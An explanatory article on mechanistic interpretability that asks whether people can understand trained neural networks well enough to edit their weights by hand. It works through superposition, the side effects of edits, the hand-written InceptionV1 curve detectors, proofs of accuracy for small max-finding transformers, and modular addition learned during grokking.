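# Can people understand a trained AI model well enough to change it by hand?

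## What it means to change a trained model by hand

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Programmers write the steps, but an automatic process called training sets the numbers that the steps multiply by. These numbers, called weights or parameters, determine what the network computes. GPT-J, a language model from 2021, has six billion weights, which anyone can download.

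Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result from it. A developer who wants a network to behave differently therefore usually trains it further. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field the paper reviews, try to work out how a network produces its behaviour. If they succeeded, developers could instead find the weights responsible for a behaviour and change them directly, much as a programmer corrects a line of code. Researchers have managed this in a handful of cases, but it is harder to say how well they understood the network each time, or how anyone could tell.

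### How a network computes, and where its weights come from

A network consists of neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If such a neuron receives 0.5 and 2, with weights 3 and −1, the sum is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so it outputs 0. The smallest possible change by hand is to a single weight. Changing the second weight to −0.5 makes the sum 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which the neuron passes on. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to know which of six billion weights to change and what else the change will affect.

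Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Activations are the numbers a network produces internally as it processes an input. They change from input to input, while the weights stay the same. A language model cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through its layers and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention, which carries information from one token to another, and blocks of ordinary neurons.

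Training starts from random weights. The training program runs the network on an example, compares the output with the desired one and computes a single number, the loss, that measures the error. It then uses calculus to find whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the process with the next example. This process doesn't require or record a reason for any weight's value. Each weight has its final value because that value, together with all the others, lowered the error on the training examples.

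A trained network may use a method that a person would not choose, or would not guess from watching the network succeed. For example, Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Testing such a model on more photographs of anglers holding fish would show that it identifies fish well, but would not reveal that it relies on the fingers.

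### Why nobody can read the weights

One obstacle is that a single weight often has no meaning of its own. In parts of a network where no function such as the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, one can apply an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation, to the activations and undo it in the weights that follow. This changes the numbers inside the network but not its output for any input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. An explanation of such a part therefore has to describe something that the transformation doesn't change.

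In layers where a ReLU or similar function acts on each neuron separately, people can interpret some of the neurons. Early layers of image classifiers, for example, contain neurons that respond to curves and little else. Such neurons are rare in language models, where polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are far more common. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that fires for pictures of cats and pictures of cars.

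Researchers therefore look for a different unit, the feature, which is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. A layer with a thousand neurons produces a thousand numbers, its activations, for each input, and these can be treated as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as sample features. Each might correspond to a direction in that space, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons. To measure how strongly a feature is present, researchers take the dot product of the activations and the direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

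This picture is a working assumption. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of a feature and only loosely adopt one. Sharkey and colleagues report that some models represent at least some things in ways that no single direction captures.

A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions that are all at right angles to one another, but it holds exponentially many that are nearly so. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The stored features interfere with one another. When one is present, the readings of the features that overlap with it also change slightly. Such interference is rare if each feature is absent from most inputs, and a ReLU can filter out part of what remains. Elhage and colleagues tested when superposition occurs by training very small networks on artificial data. The networks stored only as many features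 as they had dimensions when the features were often present, and stored more as the features became rarer. The researchers call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

Researchers call part of a network, along with its connections, a circuit when they claim it carries out one task, such as continuing a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. The standard way to check such a claim is ablation, which means switching off part of the network, or replacing that part's output with an average, and seeing what changes. If ablating the circuit stops the model from continuing repeated phrases but leaves everything else it does intact, the result supports the claim.

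Superposition also makes circuits hard to read. Suppose someone has found the features in two layers and computes the effective connection from each feature in the lower layer to each feature in the upper one. Some of these connections are useful to the model, while others exist only because features overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls the second kind interference weights and describes them as a central obstacle to moving from an account of one example to an account of the whole network. The size of a connection does not seem to show whether it is important. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, reports an experiment that ablated a subset of the connections in a trained transformer, one at a time, and measured whether the model's predictions got worse or better. Helpful and harmful connections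 appeared at every size, so anyone who studies only the large ones will miss parts of real circuits and mistake some noise for mechanism.

Anyone who wants to change a model's weights faces a difficulty, because researchers know much more about activations. Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers have paid little attention to how weights compute the structure found in activations. Some researchers start with the weights instead. A group at Goodfire, an interpretability company, splits the weights into components and requires that, for a given input, one can ablate any combination of the components it does not need, not just all of them at once.

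### Four ways to change what a model does

Take a modest wish: a language model writes British spelling and its owner wants American.

An owner who doesn't want British spelling can say so in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. The instruction changes the model's activations but not its weights, so the British spelling returns if the next prompt leaves the instruction out.

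Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, in this case texts with American spelling. The training program adjusts some or all of the weights, and the change lasts. The owner doesn't need to know which weights mattered.

Steering means adding or removing a direction in the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. It requires a claim about the model's internals, for example that a certain direction represents British spelling.

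In a direct edit, a person or program calculates a change to chosen weights from a claim about what those weights do, without retraining the network. This requires the most demanding kind of claim, because it has to connect particular weights with particular behaviour.

For someone who only wants a particular behaviour, a 2025 benchmark gives little reason to understand the model first. In that benchmark, reported by Shi and colleagues, Wu and colleagues tried to make two open language models include given concepts in their answers. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines whether the concept is present, how fluent the answer is, and how well it follows the rest of the instruction. Plain prompting scored 0.894, and fine-tuning methods came next. Steering along the difference between average activations scored 0.239. Steering along directions from a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network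 that breaks activations down into candidate features, scored 0.165. With every method tested, stronger steering made the models worse at following instructions. Later work by Jørgensen and Hansen chose the autoencoder directions more carefully and brought steering close to a fine-tuned reference model, though still below prompting.

A direct edit to a model's weights lasts, whereas a prompt or a steering step works only while someone applies it, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model without either. A direct edit can also be narrow, if the claim behind it about what the weights do is right. The edit tests that claim, because a wrong explanation of the weights should produce a wrong result. Fine-tuning doesn't provide the same test, since it can succeed without any explanation.

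### Why an edit spills over

How narrow an edit can be depends on superposition, and a case small enough to work out on paper shows why. Let a layer have two dimensions and three features, all equally important and equally rare. The best arrangement, as Elhage and colleagues find, is an equilateral triangle: three arrows of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees. In coordinates,

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.866).

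The dot product of each arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. The activations are the sum of the arrows of the features present. To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's arrow and applies a ReLU. If only feature 2 is present, the three dot products are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into 0, 1 and 0. Two numbers can therefore hold three features without error, as long as only one feature is present at a time.

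Suppose we want to remove feature 1 from the network. The obvious edit is to project it out by deleting whatever part of the activations lies along w₁, which here means setting the first coordinate to zero. We can do this while the model runs, or build the same operation into the weights that write to this layer, which makes it a direct edit. This removes feature 1, but it also removes the part of the other two arrows that lay along w₁, so w₂ becomes (0, 0.866) and w₃ becomes (0, −0.866). The readout of each falls from 1 to 0.866² = 0.75, and their mutual interference grows from −0.5 to −0.75.

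| Features present | Readings of 1, 2, 3 before the edit | Readings after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 alone | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| 3 alone | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 |
| 2 and 3 together | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

The last row is the most troublesome case because testing the features one at a time doesn't reveal the full damage. A tester who does this sees a loss of a quarter and may correct it by scaling the readings up. But when features 2 and 3 occur together, what remains of them cancels exactly, so the activations are the same as for an empty input and scaling can't recover the features.

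If a feature's direction has overlap *c* with the removed direction, its readout falls from 1 to 1 − *c*². In the triangle, *c* is −0.5, so the readout falls to 0.75. With an overlap of 0.1 it would still be 0.99, and a layer with thousands of dimensions leaves room for most overlaps to be small. In a large model, the main worry is therefore that an edit slightly disturbs very many features and badly disturbs the few that overlap strongly with the removed direction, rather than ruining everything. Nobody has listed which features those few are.

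In the triangle, one can also avoid the damage altogether by deleting the weights that write w₁ into the layer and leaving the rest of the activations alone. The readings of features 2 and 3 then stay the same. This works because the example comes with a complete list of which weights write which feature, which trained networks lack. Part of the spill-over therefore comes from not knowing which weights to delete, and better understanding could in principle reduce it.

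Does anything like this happen in real language models? Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, looked at a family of methods that rewrite a stored fact by a direct edit to one layer's weights. The layer recognises the subject of a fact by a pattern of activations, its key, and the edit attaches a new output to that key. From the formula behind these methods they derive what happens to any other subject:

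change for the other subject = *p* × change made to the edited subject,

where *p* measures how far the two keys overlap, after a rescaling that takes account of how keys vary in general. For the edited subject itself *p* is 1. If the keys are at right angles *p* is 0 and the edit leaves the other subject alone. Over many edits the unwanted changes add up.

Hu and colleagues then computed *p* for every pair among 128 subjects, in eleven models. Most values were close to zero, especially in larger models, but some pairs overlapped in every layer of every model. In four of the models, the first-layer value for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky exceeded 0.95. If someone edits that layer so that the model gives Mayakovsky's native language as French, it will give French as Bukovsky's too. In GPT-J, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" had a value of 1.00.

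The paper attributes all of this to superposition. That seems doubtful for the extreme pairs. As Shi and colleagues define it, superposition requires that the overlapping features can still be told apart, whereas a value near 1 suggests that this layer hardly distinguishes the two Vladimirs. In either case, an edit to that layer has the same side effect, a change in behaviour that the editor did not intend.

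### Routes to understanding, and ways to test it

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. People pursue this by explaining how the network works, by editing it and checking whether the result is as expected, and by verifying what it will and will not do. Progress on one of these does not guarantee progress on the others.

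An explanation alone is easy to get wrong, because people readily find patterns. In an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) that Shi and colleagues describe, annotators looked at sets of sentences that most strongly activated single neurons of BERT, an early language model, and saw a common pattern in 80 per cent of the sets. They also saw one in 82 per cent of the sets for randomly chosen directions, but in only 14 per cent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A description may therefore be convincing without identifying what the network uses. For this reason, Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from the lowest, where the activations only carry information about the feature, to the highest, where the account predicts the results of interventions that were not used to fit it.

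The same survey describes work by Marks and colleagues (2025) on a classifier meant to recognise professions but trained on data in which gender revealed the answer. They found 67 features behind the classifier's decisions in Pythia-70M, a small language model. A person read descriptions of these features and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the group the classifier served worst rose from 24.4 to 76.0 per cent, while switching off 55 features at random had no effect. The descriptions were therefore accurate enough to guide the edit. However, the person already knew which cue to remove, and the same procedure reached only 50 per cent in a larger model.

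Verifying a model takes more than a good score on examples, because examples can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. Showing that a model never does something therefore requires an argument that covers inputs nobody has tried.

Four tests make these demands concrete, and researchers disagree about how much each of them shows:

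- An explanation passes the prediction test if people can use it to foretell behaviour on inputs that they did not use to form it.
- It passes the intervention test if they can foretell from it what a stated internal change will do and what it will leave alone.
- It passes the reconstruction test if someone can rebuild the explained part from the explanation alone.
- It passes the proof test if it yields a guaranteed bound on behaviour at less cost than trying every input.

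The triangle of features passes all four tests. Its three arrows and the ReLU are enough to predict every reading, work out the table of side effects before making the edit, and rebuild the layer from scratch. They are also enough to prove that the reading is exact when one feature is present at any strength *t*, because the dot products are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2, and the ReLU removes the negative ones.

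## Curve detectors whose weights people rewrote by hand

The triangle of features had a complete description because someone designed it, but researchers have to work out the description of a trained network. In 2020 and 2021 a group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, published an early attempt in the online journal Distill. They studied ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They established what the neurons respond to, traced the weights behind the response back to the pixels, and then wrote their own weights to do the same job.

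InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so a neuron in its early layers receives input from a small window of the picture, and the network applies the same weights at every position. The ten curve detectors are neurons in the fifth layer, and each responds to curves of one orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, chose them because researchers disagreed about whether neurons track meaningful properties of images. Most accepted that first layers contain edge detectors, but many doubted reports of neurons for ears or faces. Curves lie between the two in complexity, and a program can draw as many as an experiment needs.

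### What the ten neurons respond to

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an overview of the project, describes the neurons as responding to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. To check this, the researchers first used feature visualization, which adjusts an image's pixels step by step to raise one neuron's output. The result was always a curve, even when they added a term that rewarded varied images. Since every change to the image served to raise the output, this is evidence that the neuron responds to curves themselves, not to something that tends to appear with them.

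An image made to excite a neuron as much as possible may not reveal much about how the neuron responds to ordinary photographs, so Cammarata and colleagues examined one of the ten, neuron 379, on ImageNet. It fires (gives an output above zero) in 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly. Many of the photographs that excite it most show clocks, which on their own could suggest that it detects clocks. The researchers therefore multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to neuron 379 to get that activation's contribution. The images they made from these contributions showed curves.

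Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's output, into curves, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off the neuron's orientation, and images without a curve. The four groups matched different levels of activation well. But strong activations are so rare in ImageNet that the neuron seems to fire weakly or not at all on most images he would call curves. When the researchers weighted activations by size as well as frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's average output.

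The researchers suggest that labelling errors and noisy images account for the other 45 per cent, and the contribution images did reveal faint curves in many pictures that Cammarata had sorted into the group without curves. This explanation is plausible, but the claim that the neuron has no second function then depends partly on how people interpret those images.

Drawn curves gave cleaner evidence. The best of them raised neurons' activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and colour made little difference. To test whether any shape with the right slant would activate the neurons as strongly, the team drew angles and gradually rounded them into curves. The strongest response rose with each step. The drawings also showed a weakness in the neurons, because barely visible changes in radius or orientation could move the activation by several standard deviations.

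Finally, the researchers rotated photographs that excite one of the neurons. Its output fell in a bell-shaped curve while the output of the neuron for the next orientation rose. The ten neurons' orientations are unevenly spaced around the circle, with two wide gaps and some narrower ones. Other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations help fill these gaps.

### From edges to curves in five layers

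The weights that produce this response build up shapes in stages. The first layer contains Gabor filters, which are neurons whose weights form positive and negative stripes. Each responds to an edge at one angle and in one exact place, with a particular side dark. A neuron in the second layer adds up the outputs of several Gabor filters at similar angles, including pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. It therefore responds to the edge whichever side is dark, even if the edge shifts slightly.

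The third layer combines edges along straight paths to detect lines and along bent paths to detect very small curves. The fourth layer combines these into longer lines and larger curves. Curve neurons in both layers also respond weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees. Cammarata and colleagues call these weak responses echoes, and the ten neurons in the fifth layer don't have them.

The ten curve detectors get most of their input from the line and early curve neurons in the fourth layer. The connection from an early curve neuron to a curve detector is a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position. If the two neurons have the same orientation, the large positive weights form a curve in the grid, and an early curve neuron firing at any point along that curve raises the detector's output. If the orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative.

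A simplified calculation suggests how this removes the echoes. Let five positions along the curve have weight 1 from the early neuron of the same orientation and −1 from the early neuron of the opposite one. Suppose that each early neuron outputs 1 for its own curve and 0.2 for the opposite curve, and ignore the fact that the two curves pass through different points. Then

matching curve: 5 × 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 4
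opposite curve: 5 × 0.2 − 5 × 1 = −4

The ReLU turns −4 into 0, so the later neuron responds only to the matching curve. The numbers are invented, but the signs are the ones Olah and colleagues read from the trained weights.

### One pattern of weights, rotated

Even this one step involves 400 weights, because four early and four later curve neurons have 16 connections between them, with 25 weights each. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined neurons at four orientations 90 degrees apart and found that the pattern of weights depends on the angle between the two neurons. If both neurons are turned by 90 degrees, the pattern turns with them. There are only four relative angles, so four patterns describe all 16 connections, and nobody has to explain the 400 weights separately.

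The mathematical name for this is equivariance. A function *f* is equivariant if

*f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*)

for every transformation *g* in some set. Here *x* is the image around a point, *f*(*x*) is the list of the ten neurons' outputs and *g* is a rotation. On the left, someone rotates the image and then reads the neurons. On the right, they read the neurons first and then move each output along to the neuron for the new orientation. If the two agree, an account of one neuron serves for all ten. The earlier families of edges, lines and small curves have the same symmetry, and over the whole circuit it cuts the amount to explain by a factor of about fifty.

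Olah and colleagues compare this to finding one function copied throughout a program's code, which a reader has to understand only once. They caution that finding the families first took a lot of work, and that an account that treats a family as uniform will miss any slightly different connections or small exceptions in individual neurons. They chose the four neurons in their example because the weights were clean and the spacing even, so the rest of the family is probably messier.

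To test whether the symmetry was an accident of one network, the researchers trained a new model in which they forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly because they hadn't tried to tune it, but it did learn curve detectors and several other families of neurons familiar from InceptionV1. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) adds theoretical support by proving that if a network's overall function is equivariant, some choice of weights gives the same function with every layer equivariant too. The proof assumes that the function largely determines the weights, which mathematicians have shown for many kinds of network but not for all.

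Photographs have a top and a bottom, so treating rotated versions of a shape alike is only partly useful for classifying them. In InceptionV1, families of detectors that are rotated copies of one another become less prominent in the middle layers, where mirror-image pairs are common, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right. The shortcut of treating detectors as rotated copies, which made the curve detectors manageable, therefore helps less in deeper layers.

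### Writing the weights from the explanation

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes how one of the researchers set the weights of a new network from an explanation of how InceptionV1 detects curves, without looking at InceptionV1's own weights. According to the slides of Olah's 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. The new network has around 50,000 weights. A short program can produce that many because it generates whole families of them by rotating a few patterns.

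Cammarata and colleagues then showed both networks the same drawn curves. They reported that the hand-made neurons approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. The learned neurons also respond to curves in many colours and textures, but the hand-made ones do not.

The match shows that the explanation is complete enough to work. A programmer couldn't have built working detectors from a description that only sounded right, like the patterns that annotators saw in random directions of BERT. But the match doesn't prove that InceptionV1 computes curves in the way the explanation describes, because different weights can produce the same response. The evidence for that comes from the weights that the researchers had read beforehand.

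The hand-made neurons were a copy built alongside the original, not yet a direct edit to it. They matched the original neurons on drawn curves, but this does not show how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs if they replaced its own. Later layers use the outputs of the curve neurons to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, and they may also use responses that the copy lacks.

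### What the explanation leaves out

The researchers' account covers the large weights. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues acknowledge many smaller ones whose role they don't understand. These may matter too, since later work found that helpful connections in a transformer come in every size. The researchers also simplified the connections they drew. Many of the neurons receive input through two successive sets of weights with a ReLU in between, but the researchers multiplied the two sets together as if the ReLU weren't there.

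Short lines at right angles to the curve slightly excite the curve neurons, an effect that Cammarata and colleagues call combing. Combing has no agreed explanation. It may arise because some curved objects have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock's rim, or it may be a by-product of how earlier layers detect edges. The researchers thought editing the circuit could remove it.

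The ten neurons were also favourable choices. They lie close to the pixels, so a person can follow every connection back to something visible, and each appears to have a single function. Elsewhere, InceptionV1 has polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. For example, *Zoom In* describes a clean car detector in a middle layer whose output the next layer spreads over neurons that mainly detect dogs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

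The program rebuilt hundreds of InceptionV1's neurons, a few per cent of the network's total of about 10,000. Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of them quite well, but he also wrote that no human being understood any non-trivial network, and proposed InceptionV1 as the obvious one to try to understand in full. The team expected to spend a week on the curve family and spent months. They wrote 50,000 weights, while GPT-J has six billion, 120,000 times as many.

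Later work on the same layers has found more features but has not extended the hand-written weights. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders revealed more curve detectors in some of the gaps between the ten orientations. Neurons that had looked uninterpretable contribute to them. The original list was therefore incomplete even for curves, the most thoroughly studied family in the network. Anyone rewriting a larger part of the network would have to account for features spread across neurons like these. Networks that a language model writes from scratch, which a later section covers, avoid this problem because they have no learned original to match.

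### The tests it passes

The hand-written weights pass the reconstruction test to a good approximation for the shape of curves, but fail it for colour and texture. Few explanations of a trained network get this far, because nobody tries to rebuild any part of the network from most of them.

The researchers' account also passes much of the prediction test. They formed it largely from photographs and the weights, and it held for drawn curves and rotated photographs. But its predictions are coarse, giving the orientation at which a neuron will fire but not the jumps of several standard deviations caused by tiny changes to a drawing.

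Olah and colleagues set the intervention test as a standard in *Zoom In*, writing that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will change. Their clearest example comes from a different circuit in InceptionV1, which has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. When they removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right, as their account of the circuit implies. This result shows what the edit breaks, but passing the test also requires predicting what the edit leaves unchanged. The comparison on drawn curves provides neither kind of evidence for the curve neurons.

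This explanation cannot pass the proof test. A guaranteed bound would have to hold for every image, but the explanation doesn't account for the slightly altered images that make the neurons' activations change sharply.

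## Small transformers whose accuracy was proved from an explanation

Some researchers have looked for guaranteed bounds on a model's accuracy at tasks much simpler than recognising images. These tasks have so few possible inputs that researchers can test them all and compare any bound with the exact accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, chose one of the simplest, finding the largest of K whole numbers. They trained small transformers to do this, worked out how the transformers found the answer, and used that explanation to prove a lower bound on the transformers' accuracy.

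In the main experiment K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention layer, no ordinary neurons and 8,320 weights. The researchers trained 151 of these networks from different random starting weights, showing each one less than 2.5 per cent of the possible sequences. On average the trained networks answer 99.92 per cent of all sequences correctly.

### How the networks find the largest number

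A network gives its answer at the last position, where the attention layer gathers information from all four numbers. The layer computes a score for each number, raises *e* to the power of each score, and divides each result by their sum, which gives each number a share between 0 and 1. It then adds up the numbers' contributions to the output, weighted by their shares.

The researchers found from the weights that the score depends almost entirely on the size of the number. Each increase of 1 in the number raises the score by about 1.24, and *e*^1.24 is about 3.4, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. They also found that what the layer passes on from a number mostly raises the output for that number. In the sequence 5, 19, 20, 10, the 20 gets about 77 per cent of the attention, the 19 gets about 23 per cent, and the other two get almost none. The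 network therefore outputs 20.

Copying becomes unreliable for the smallest numbers, up to about 6. This hardly affects accuracy, because it matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01 per cent of sequences.

Two checks support this account. The first uses the 64-by-64 table of scores for every pairing of a last number with an attended number. A standard decomposition splits this table into patterns and measures their strength. The strongest pattern, in which scores rise with size, has a strength of about 7,800, and the next strongest has 13. In the second check, the researchers ablated the part of the scores that depends on a number's position in the sequence, and average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

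### From an explanation to a guarantee

The most direct proof of a network's accuracy is to run it on every input. With a vocabulary of *d* numbers and K positions, there are *d* choices for the first position, *d* for the next, and so on, which makes

*d* × *d* × … × *d* = *d*^K

sequences. For *d* = 64 and K = 4 that is 16,777,216, and Gross and colleagues estimate that checking them all takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Every further position multiplies the number of sequences by 64. For K = 20 the check would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which they put at 2⁷⁰ times the cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020.

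A cheaper proof has to settle many sequences at once. Take the sequence 5, 9, 50, 12. The network is right if no wrong answer outscores 50. For any given wrong answer, that depends on whether a certain sum is negative. If we ignore the order of the numbers, each position adds one term to this sum, and the term depends only on the number there and on the last number, 12. Let *F* be the terms for 50 and 12 together, and let *h*(5) and *h*(9) be the other two terms. Suppose we have run the network on two simpler sequences and found it right on both:

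5, 5, 50, 12: *F* + 2*h*(5) < 0
9, 9, 50, 12: *F* + 2*h*(9) < 0

Adding the two lines and halving gives *F* + *h*(5) + *h*(9) < 0. So the network is also right on 5, 9, 50, 12, a sequence nobody has run it on.

The same argument works for longer sequences. The researchers only need to check sequences that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 such combinations, however long the sequence is. The researchers assume the worst possible order for each combination, and if a check fails, they count all the sequences that depend on it as wrong. The true accuracy is therefore at least as high as the guarantee. This cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than running every input, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 per cent on average.

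The cubic proof uses little of the explanation beyond the layout of the network and the fact that order hardly matters. To avoid checking *d*³ combinations, the researchers had to use the rest of the explanation. Numbers far below the largest get almost no attention, so their contribution makes little difference. The researchers could therefore assume the worst contribution for all of them together instead of checking each one. This fails when another number comes close to the largest, and the proof then counts the sequence as wrong. For the network the researchers studied most closely, the proof counts about 7 per cent of sequences as wrong for this reason.

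They wrote 100 variants of this shorter proof, which makes 102 strategies with the cubic proof and the exhaustive check, and ran them on all 151 networks. A selection shows the range:

| Proof strategy | Operations (rounded) | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Treat all sufficiently small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
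| The same, but bound the parts of each sum separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Treat small numbers together and never compute the full table of scores | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The proofs save more computation as the sequences get longer. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on longer sequences or a larger vocabulary. With 64 numbers, the cubic proof guaranteed an accuracy of 94.1 per cent for K = 5, 91.4 per cent for K = 10 and 88.4 per cent for K = 20, in under two minutes. Nobody could run every input for K = 20, so the explanation made possible a guarantee that testing could not provide.

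### Why shorter proofs give weaker guarantees

The table shows that shorter proofs give looser bounds, meaning that the accuracy they guarantee is further below the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations, since the written-out proof is essentially a record of the calculation. They also estimate how many values each proof has to look up because the explanation doesn't supply them. This number falls from about 2³⁰ for the exhaustive check to 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof and 2¹² or 2¹³ for the shorter ones, so the shorter proofs rely on more understanding even though their guarantees are weaker.

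This happens because a short proof replaces parts of the network with a simpler description, and whatever the description leaves out lowers the accuracy that the proof can guarantee. A more accurate description leaves out less. The researchers compared networks using proofs of the same length that reduce the table of scores to its strongest pattern. The bound tended to be tighter when that pattern described more of a network's table. A bound can therefore be used to grade an explanation, but only among proofs of similar length.

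Some of the loss comes from bounding parts of a calculation separately. Suppose that one part of a network adds either 10 or −10, depending on the last number, and another part always adds the opposite, so their sum is always 0. Someone who bounds each part separately has to allow for −10 from both, a total of −20. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average effect of one part into the other before bounding them. That adjustment alone raised the average guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

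The same problem becomes much worse when errors multiply. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices (grids of numbers). After the researchers removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, what remained looked like noise. In the network they examined, the product of these four remainders could shift the difference between two scores by no more than 1.85. The scores for one number and the next differ by about 7, so a shift of that size is harmless.

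However, finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which is the long computation that a short proof is meant to avoid. If we know only the size of each remainder, we have to assume that all four combine in the worst possible way, so we multiply their sizes. Measuring size by how far each matrix can stretch a list of numbers gives a bound of about 43. A measure that takes less computation gives 2,732. Going from 0 all the way to 63 makes a difference of only about 440, so a proof using the larger bound couldn't rule out that noise decides every answer. The researchers found better inequalities, but the one that needed the least computation still allowed a shift of 97, and a proof that used it guaranteed an accuracy of only 29 per cent for this network.

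The remainders do largely cancel, but nobody has an explanation for this that is shorter than the calculation itself. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no such explanation. This would limit the approach, since a larger network has many more matrices in sequence. The researchers suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which the next section discusses.

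### Addition on a circle

A person might have guessed the method that the largest-number networks use, but a network trained on modular addition learned a less obvious one. In modular addition, the result starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, this time with ordinary neurons, to add numbers modulo 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113.

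They found that the network places the numbers on a circle. It represents a number *a* by the sine and cosine of the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the return to 0 after 113 happens by itself because the angle has gone all the way round. The network obtains the sum through the identities that schoolchildren learn:

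cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For each possible answer *c*, it then computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which has its greatest value, 1, when *c* is correct.

One frequency wouldn't clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones. With *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 is off by 14 × 8 = 112 parts of a circle with 113 parts, which is almost a full turn, so its cosine is 0.998. The network therefore adds up the results for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer has a cosine of 1 at all five. At frequency 35, for example, the same wrong answer is off by two full turns and almost half of another, so its cosine is −0.99.

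Several experiments support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. Replacing the scores with that sum slightly lowered the loss on unseen examples. Ablating the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while ablating the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved its performance. The explanation therefore passes the intervention test, at least for these ablations.

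The explanation also let researchers detect progress during training that accuracy didn't show. These networks first memorise their training examples and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly, a delay known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that a network's performance when they left it only the five frequencies improved steadily before its accuracy on new examples jumped.

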